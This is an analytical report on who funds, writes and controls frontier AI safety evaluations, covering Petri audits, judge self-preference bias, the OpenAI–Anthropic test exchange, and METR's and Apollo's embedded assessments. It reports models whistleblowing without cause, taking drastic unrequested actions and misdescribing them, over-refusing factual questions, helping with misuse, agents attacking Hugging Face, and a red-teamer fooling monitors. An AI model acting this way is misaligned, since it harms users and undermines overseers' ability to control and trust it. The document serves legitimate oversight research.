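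Some payments buy very little influence. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 and gave it compute credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent on FrontierMath's Tier 4. That score may have been slightly too low, because connection errors spoiled 8 of the 48 attempts and Epoch generally counted those as wrong.

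A full purchase gives the payer the most power, but it is public. Anthropic can see that OpenAI owns Promptfoo and decide how to respond. A commission can stay hidden for as long as the contract allows, and until it is disclosed, readers will assume the test is independent. The most harmful clause in the FrontierMath contract was therefore probably the one that let OpenAI decide when Epoch could name it as the funder. A tester can refuse to sign such a clause, and an honest funder would lose almost nothing by leaving it out.

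## Tests that developers write: Petri and the OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

A developer can influence a test without paying anyone by writing the test itself. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program for testing AI models for misbehaviour, and has since used it to assess every new Claude model. In the first published comparison using Petri, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first. But in August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, and Anthropic rated one of OpenAI's models as better behaved than its own Claude Opus 4.

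### How Petri runs an audit

Nvidia's garak mostly sends a chatbot short hostile requests, while Petri stages whole conversations using three AI models: an auditor, a target and a judge.

A researcher first writes a scenario, usually a paragraph long, and says which behaviour to look for. The hospital scenario might read, "The chatbot sorts billing records and finds, deep in the files, that a manager has charged patients for operations that never took place."

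The auditor makes up everything else, including the instructions for the target (the model under test), the user's messages and the tools. If the target tries to open a file or email the police, the auditor writes a fake result, so no real email goes out. When the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default.

The judge then reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The current version covers 38 such qualities, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The judge scores each one from 1 to 10 and explains the score in writing, citing particular messages, so a person can check the worst cases.

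The tool's main benefit is speed. Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues, who built it, reported in *Petri* that they took about 15 minutes to recreate a test that had taken more than an afternoon to build from scratch.

### The first results

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 leading models, using 111 scenarios. They covered deception, sycophancy, encouraging a user's delusions, helping with harmful requests, resisting shutdown, seeking power and cheating on tasks.

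Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored about 0.15 for overall misaligned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. Anthropic ranked its own model first, slightly ahead of GPT-5. GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 scored between 0.42 and 0.44. Sonnet 4.5 also had the lowest scores for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions, while the much older Claude Opus 3 was among the worst on both.

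Anthropic also published a result unfavourable to its own models. In some scenarios, the target model worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic thinks that today's models should not generally report such things to outsiders on their own initiative, because they often misunderstand what they see. For example, some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets. Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest whistleblowing score, at about 0.8, and GPT-5 had the lowest, at about 0.25.

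Anthropic called the comparison "very provisional". It said that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases, and that current models have limits as auditors. Fronsdal and colleagues added that many transcripts contained anachronisms or technical slips that revealed the scenario was a test, and that judges could be inconsistent in borderline cases.

### Who maintains Petri now

Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation software. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic donates Petri alignment audits to independent Meridian Labs* (2026) gives the date as 7 May 2026. Anthropic said the move would keep the tool independent of any AI developer, so that people would see its results as neutral. Anthropic did not say in the announcement who pays for Meridian's work on Petri.

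Britain's AI Security Institute is the most important outside user of Petri. It used an early version to test Sonnet 4.5 before Petri was public, and later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The institute's red team now develops Petri with Meridian. Other researchers have also built on the code, for instance in *A multi-agent extension for Petri*.

Anthropic no longer controls future versions of Petri after the handover, but the tool still contains much of its work, including most of the scenarios. Meridian's instructions for new users also include a sample command that names one Claude model as auditor, another as judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as target. Anyone who copies it will have two of Anthropic's models question and grade a competitor's. Users can name any models, and Meridian could remove the problem by changing a few words in the example.

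### How bias can enter without intent

People who write tests tend to think of faults they have already seen. At an AI developer, their colleagues are often training the next model to avoid those same faults.

Suppose one company has worked hard to reduce flattery in its model and another has worked hard to protect privacy. The first company's model fails 5 per cent of flattery scenarios and 30 per cent of privacy scenarios, and the second company's model does the reverse. Each company could, in good faith, write a test that favours its own model. If the first company's test has 80 flattery scenarios and 20 privacy scenarios, its model fails 10 and the second company's model fails 25. If the second company's test has 80 privacy scenarios and 20 flattery scenarios, the totals are reversed.

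The direction of this bias can change over time. A scenario based on a developer's own failures makes its models look bad until the developer fixes the fault, and good afterwards. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) suggests trying out draft scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is practical, since a scenario in which no model misbehaves is of little use. But it favours scenarios that exposed weaknesses in earlier Claude models, which Anthropic has had time to address. It is less likely to produce scenarios that expose a weakness found only in Gemini.

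A model may also behave better in a test than with real users because it suspects it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which Anthropic admitted made its score harder to compare with those of the other models.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote unconvincing scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. With both changes, Claude models mentioned being in a test a median of 47.3 per cent less often. Recent Claude models still mentioned it much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. Nobody knows how often a model suspects a test without mentioning it.

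Most models misbehaved about as often after these changes as before. This is mildly reassuring, because if suspicion had been restraining them, they should have misbehaved more once they were less suspicious. However, the rewritten scenarios also made the temptations harder to notice, and some models missed them. This could have offset an increase in misbehavior caused by lower suspicion.

### Do judge models favour their own family?

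If a judge model made by Alibaba scores answers from Alibaba's Qwen higher than others, it is hard to tell whether the judge is biased or the answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing each judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a way to manage without a gold standard for every answer. They took four families of open models and had a judge from each family compare answers from every pair of families. With 194 prompts, six pairs, two orders of presentation and four judges, this produced 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, only those of its relatives. For each family f, they then calculated

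lift(f) = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges j

where P(j, f) is the share of support that judge j gives to answers from family f. The answers are the same in both terms, so their quality cancels out.

| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma (Google) | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
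| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi (01.AI) | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama (Meta) | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The last row differs by a tenth of a point because of rounding.)

All four judges favoured their own family, by an average of 6.7 points. A cruder method, which compares how one judge treats different families, would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since each word or word fragment was, on average, about twice as predictable to the judges in answers from their own family as in other answers.

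Awuni and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini as judges, and their judges picked the better of two answers, whereas Petri's judges score one transcript at a time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used a method closer to Petri's. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked answers against a list of criteria. For programming tasks, running the code showed whether each criterion was met. GPT-5 was right 97 per cent of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models, and Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely.

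On medical conversations, where quality is more a matter of opinion, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges. Sonnet 4.5 gave itself about 1.5 points and GPT-5 about 1.9. Pombal and colleagues also found stronger self-preference on criteria that describe something bad. Most of Petri's scales are of this kind. A panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

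Other studies have had mixed results. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge was biased against its own by 2.8 points. *UDA* (2025) reports that some judges overrate their own answers by up to 90 per cent and others underrate them by up to 38 per cent. Users therefore have to measure each judge's bias rather than assume it favours its maker's models.

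In Petri's first study, a bias of a few points could easily have decided whether Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 came first, but it could hardly explain the gap of more than a quarter of the scale between those two and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Petri 2.0 made the judging fairer. Anthropic ran 181 scenarios twice on each target, once with a Claude auditor and once with a GPT auditor, and judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored all 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, which were about equal. According to a page of notes titled *Petri*, Anthropic used a similar mix for the later Claude Mythos Preview.

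However, the panel had no judge from xAI. If each judge favoured its own family by 6 points, Claude, GPT and Gemini models would each gain 2 points on average and xAI's Grok would gain nothing. Grok 4 stood out in this study for deceiving users. The scores are not the only evidence of this, because Anthropic's staff also read the transcripts and found that Grok repeatedly took drastic steps nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them. But xAI could reasonably ask for a rerun with a judge from a company outside the comparison.

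### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results simultaneously on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

All of these models were already on sale. Each company switched off some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the same public interface as ordinary customers. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards, following a dispute over its terms of use.

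OpenAI (2025) chose tests of whether models obey the right instructions, resist jailbreaks, invent facts and scheme:

| What OpenAI tested | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Users try to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than Claude |
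| Getting facts right | Questions about people and other facts, with no web access | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 answered far more and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempt the model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the companies |

On one set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Because o3 gave more correct answers but also made more errors, the ranking depends on which is counted. OpenAI reported both, and said that Claude's caution made it less useful.

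The jailbreak test shows how a developer's own grader can make a rival's model look less safe. One request asked how a landlord could turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused flatly and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and said the landlord had to apply them equally to everyone. The automatic grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. The scores alone made Claude look easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's best models, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from the grader.

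Other tests had the opposite bias. OpenAI built almost all of the scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. It also found some of its trick conversations by attacking particular models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. OpenAI warned that this made direct comparisons unfair and said that Claude's win over o3 in one of these tests was to be expected.

Anthropic used automated auditors of the kind that became Petri to test for sycophancy, self-preservation, whistleblowing and help with misuse. Its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, rated o3 as better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. The other three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did worse than Claude, particularly on misuse. They were more willing to help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, according to Techzine's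 *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Claude was more cautious but often sycophantic, and sometimes went along with users' delusions.

OpenAI accepted most of the criticism and said that GPT-5, released shortly before the results came out, was much better on sycophancy and misuse. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5 in the exchange, so readers at first had to rely on OpenAI's claim. Petri's first study supported it two months later, when GPT-5 scored almost as well as Sonnet 4.5.

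Neither company appears to have published a second exchange. Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models without having them test Claude in return. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported cases of leading models sabotaging code and helping with fraud. The team included people from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute.

### Is a competitor a good tester?

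A competitor has the skill and motive to find faults in a company's models, and no reason to hide them. It also has a reason to exaggerate, but the other company's engineers can check its work and complain in public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also knew that each was about to publish a report on the other's models.

That threat might also lead two companies that test each other every year to go easy, each expecting the same in return. Like the members of MLCommons, they share an interest in making AI look safe enough to buy. The 2025 results do not look lenient, since they include a report that a rival's model helped with terrorist plans. But the companies chose the tests, the models and the publication date themselves, and Google, Meta and xAI took no part.

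An exchange could be a better check if the companies agreed to hold one before every major release and let an outsider choose some of the tests. OpenAI said that government institutes in Britain and the United States would be especially useful for standardizing the tests.

### What outside replication can settle

Brundage founded AVERI on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", in the words of Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But banning developers' tests would remove a chance to find problems early. Anthropic can run Petri on a Claude model before anyone outside has access to it, while there is still time to retrain it. Its staff also see failures first. They described whistleblowing in Claude 4's system card months before releasing a tool that let others look for it in any model.

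The scarcity argument is weaker for writing the tool than for using it early. Petri came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the first study used a public interface to access every model. A university that could afford the fees could probably have built something similar. But nobody else had released such a tool in this form, and the AI Security Institute adopted Anthropic's version even though it employs many experts.

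Petri's code and scenarios are public, so outsiders can settle several doubts about its results. They can rerun the 181 scenarios with a different auditor and judge to see whether Claude still does as well, and have people score a sample of transcripts without knowing which model produced them. They can also add scenarios based on Gemini's or Grok's known failures to see how much the original choice of scenarios mattered.

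Outsiders can also test whether this sort of auditing finds faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted flaws, such as a hidden loyalty or a habit of flattering users, which the models do not disclose when asked. An auditor that misses many of these flaws would probably miss accidental ones too. Some of the same people built Petri and AuditBench, so it would help if others built models with planted flaws too.

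Repeating a test is less useful when the model recognises it, because the model may behave just as well the second time. A hidden set of new scenarios would help, as it would with garak, but to run them, an outsider has to send harmful-looking requests to the developer's own service. Meridian warns that model providers may block accounts that send too many such requests.

Replication also cannot reveal a harm that no scenario covers. Petri's conversations normally end after 30 turns, so rerunning them would not show how a teenager fares after months of nightly use. Finding such gaps requires looking at what has gone wrong for people who use chatbots, and doctors, teachers and parents may be better placed to do that than a developer's staff.

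## Outside evaluators that depend on developers: METR and Apollo Research

Anyone who can pay the fees can repeat a Petri audit on a model already on sale, but an outsider needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or how the company uses its models internally. METR and Apollo Research have had more of this access than most. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Both work independently of the developers they assess, but a developer can refuse them access.

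### How much testing outsiders do

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. The preliminary 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. The other 166 or so average just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

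A small set of charities, companies and governments also pays for much of the outside work. The researchers found significantly more overlap in funding than would occur if funders picked evaluators at random. This matters to a buyer who sees that two outside groups have approved a model. If both groups rely on the same donor, and that donor mainly worries about biological weapons, neither may have looked hard at other risks.

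The study could trace only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. A tester with an undisclosed sponsor would look independent, as Epoch AI did when it announced FrontierMath. A simple tally also counts a quick run of a public benchmark the same as a month of work inside a company. The study can't determine from these numbers whether money changed any result.

### Payment, free tokens and permission to publish

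METR takes no money from AI companies. Its listed donors include charities, pooled funds, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, while Transluce accepts money from people at Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Developers charge for their models by the token, which is a word or part of a word, so free tokens are a kind of compute credit. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's allowance would be worth many millions of dollars if METR sold it, and that an organisation in this position is not financially independent. OpenAI's own policy lists credits as a form of compensation, which gives the argument some support.

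METR can't pay salaries with the tokens that developers supply, and if it bought tokens instead, its donors' money would go to the companies it tests. The developers' power to stop supplying tokens is probably a bigger problem than the tokens' value. Microsoft had the same power over Lelapa AI's cloud credits.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some decline, and OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results.

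Apollo Research is tied to OpenAI in a different way, through joint research. The two have tested training methods meant to prevent scheming and studied how models behave when they detect that they are being watched. Apollo may now have to judge methods that it helped to develop or test. Still, some of the joint findings have been unfavourable to OpenAI. One study showed that as training continues, models can increasingly favour whatever a grader seems to want over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher. If a developer that Apollo assesses bought it, Apollo would have a commercial reason to please that developer.

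A tester's right to publish can matter more than payment. OpenAI deserves some credit for releasing excerpts in 2025 from its contracts with outside testers. The tester, called the "Supplier", had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI said it checked for confidential information and factual accuracy. Both checks have legitimate uses, but a company that must approve a report's accuracy can also dispute its conclusions. The contract treated the tester's work and any output from unreleased models as confidential. The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so a tester could not freely tell readers what it had promised.

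METR and Apollo Research both published reports on OpenAI's models after such reviews, so the clause did not stop outsiders from publishing. But readers could not tell from those reports what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The next month Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

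Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. This is an improvement on a contract that requires approval for the whole report, because Anthropic cannot suppress an unwelcome conclusion by withholding approval.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants outsiders to see material it won't release. Some of it would help criminals, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read it and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

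METR meets the financial part of this test better than the operational part, since it works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, with Anthropic's models. Any embedded evaluator would have the same difficulty. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the evaluator would belong to a company that has announced plans to invest in Anthropic, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule on shares.

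Gyges rejects the comparison with banks, partly because bank supervisors have state power and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges made this argument a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but the objection still applies. Publication rights protect what METR writes about what it has seen, but Anthropic could still decline to show it anything more.

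### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September, after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Each has agreed a scope with OpenAI:

| Assessor | Subject | Time or first stage | A notable limit |
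|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Apollo needs confirmation before publishing what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | The first stage covers only that run |
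| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Continuing work | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.)

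METR can decide what to search for and which experiments to try within the chosen run, according to the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But a problem that first appeared in a smaller run would fall outside the first stage.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

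All this gives OpenAI a lot of control, but readers will be able to see much of it. If OpenAI refuses to show Transluce the test results for one model, readers will learn that it refused.

The ban on publishing results from internal models is harder to defend. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before customers see it. Testing only the finished version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which began earlier in development. Apollo benefits if people accept this argument, since it is one of the few organisations that do such work, but the argument is sound. Under the ban, Transluce could find that an internal model lies to OpenAI's staff and be unable to tell the public, although the Safety and Security Committee would receive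 the full findings.

OpenAI may also ask assessors to remove confidential information or delay publication. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind it. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own limits essential to the agreement.

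The rule on information from employees is stricter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate evidence, for instance in the system's logs. The rule stops Apollo from publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the easiest way to learn about a problem. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal.

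Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

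OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI has broken Altman's promise but still deserves credit for voluntarily letting credible outsiders in. That seems fair, because Transluce will learn things from six weeks with some internal documents that it would not learn from years of testing from outside.

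Goodfire is unusual in the group. It studies the internal workings of models, and its main job will be to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and fix training runs. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a large conflict of interest.

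OpenAI can end these arrangements by letting its pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be negotiating the terms of its second report while writing its first.

### What METR published about Anthropic

METR has already published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim.

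Much of the evidence came from a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that it had found in earlier research that accurate replies to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would shift the result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people. More importantly, METR thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

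METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR published its review of the original version and an updated review that anticipated the changes, and told readers to use the first. Publishing both is useful because the updated review alone would have left out Anthropic's mistakes and METR's criticism of them.

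A later case shows how redaction can remove the support for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in place. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the report was less confident. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

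Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the figure had been 1.2. Only someone with access to the private report could have pointed out how wide a range of figures the wording allowed.

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

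Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the redacted pages explained how to double the speed of AI research, publishing them might well make the world less safe, and would help Anthropic's competitors. But METR also says that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Readers would most want a second opinion when the evidence is this uncertain, and nobody outside can give one.

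Redaction affected an earlier assessment less. Between February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. The main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

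For the same project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and acted as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Current models would find this much harder because the monitors can also read a model's reasoning. If the monitors had read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the researcher almost at once.

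It is less clear how unwelcome alarming findings are. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that a frightening test result is also evidence of an impressive product. An investor might be pleased to read that Anthropic is doing research twice as fast, and Amodei had already cited the acceleration as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. The review of the February report is therefore better evidence of METR's independence, because a miscounted survey gives no one a reason to invest in the company.

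### Donors, marriages and job moves

METR's indirect ties to Anthropic are mainly through Coefficient Giving, a charity known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of the charity's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Gyges reports that its main funders are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity and used to run it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

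The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies 30 to 40 per cent of all funding for AI safety research. The estimate is shaky because the article gives $336 million as both the total for AI safety since 2017 and the total for all causes since 2011. The article reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic has influenced a grant, but it also found no mechanism that would prevent such influence.

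METR has reduced its dependence on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but its current list of named donors does not include Coefficient Giving. Gyges replies that METR has since received $10 million from a Coefficient Giving-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits having no proof.

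Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a group that scores developers on their safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, which looks bad given these ties, but it has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, and it publishes its method. Anyone who suspects favouritism can apply the same 65 criteria to Anthropic and Google and see whether the order changes. SaferAI could help by publishing a conflict-of-interest policy, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says it lacks.

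These donors have mixed interests. Moskovitz and Tallinn gain if Anthropic's shares rise, but they also give away large sums because they worry about AI, money they could have kept if they cared only about profit. An evaluator who wanted to please them would have trouble knowing whether to reassure or alarm the public.

Relying heavily on a few donors is risky even if they never interfere. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Its tax filing doesn't explain the fall, which may only reflect the timing of large grants. Redwood kept working by spending its savings. An evaluator with smaller savings would have had to close or quickly find another funder, and AI developers are among the few with enough money.

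METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges considers these ties the most serious objection to METR's role, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

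A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That addresses the concern about the investigation, but METR is now assessing OpenAI again. Under Transluce's agreement, a serious dispute with OpenAI can go to a committee of that same board. If METR has similar terms, Christiano should stay out of any dispute involving METR. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain.

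Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from AI companies are well suited to judge AI models. This is true, and it would be a waste to bar them all. But METR could use a former Anthropic employee's knowledge without ignoring the conflict by assigning that person to OpenAI's models for a couple of years.

Gyges expects METR to go easy on Anthropic, but some of METR's other critics presumably expect it to exaggerate the danger of AI. Curi notes that they have attacked evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. METR's mix of alarming and reassuring conclusions doesn't fit either theory very well.

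### Staff, money and access

METR's fundraising is strong evidence that some donors will pay for independent testing. In late 2025, METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. By August, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to fund about 14 such programmes for a year without any money from AI companies. Less well-known evaluators may find donors harder to persuade.

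METR also reported strong interest from candidates in its progress report for March to June 2026, and said it had hired excellent researchers, including some from leading doctoral programmes. It is still far smaller than the companies it examines, with about 35 staff, according to Gyges, against thousands at Anthropic. Six people now work in Anthropic's offices while others prepare to assess OpenAI. Even at twice its size, METR might be able to check only a sample of what either company does.

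Esposito and Zhang documented the premium that experts earn for writing the hardest tasks, but suspect that even these wages are below the work's value to society. They want governments to set up evaluation institutes with special programmes to recruit and pay such experts, and laws to protect the institutes from the companies they test.

Some tests need equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. Testing this meant retraining the models, and OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the big developers had the machines and skill to do so on a large scale. It therefore did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. Their comments led to changes in the final tests, and OpenAI recorded which suggestions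 it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

A review of this kind makes sensible use of scarce experts, because checking an experiment takes far less work than repeating it. But the reviewers could see only the experiments OpenAI chose to run. If OpenAI had stopped the retraining too early, the reviewers would have had to notice from the records that a more determined attacker might have got further.

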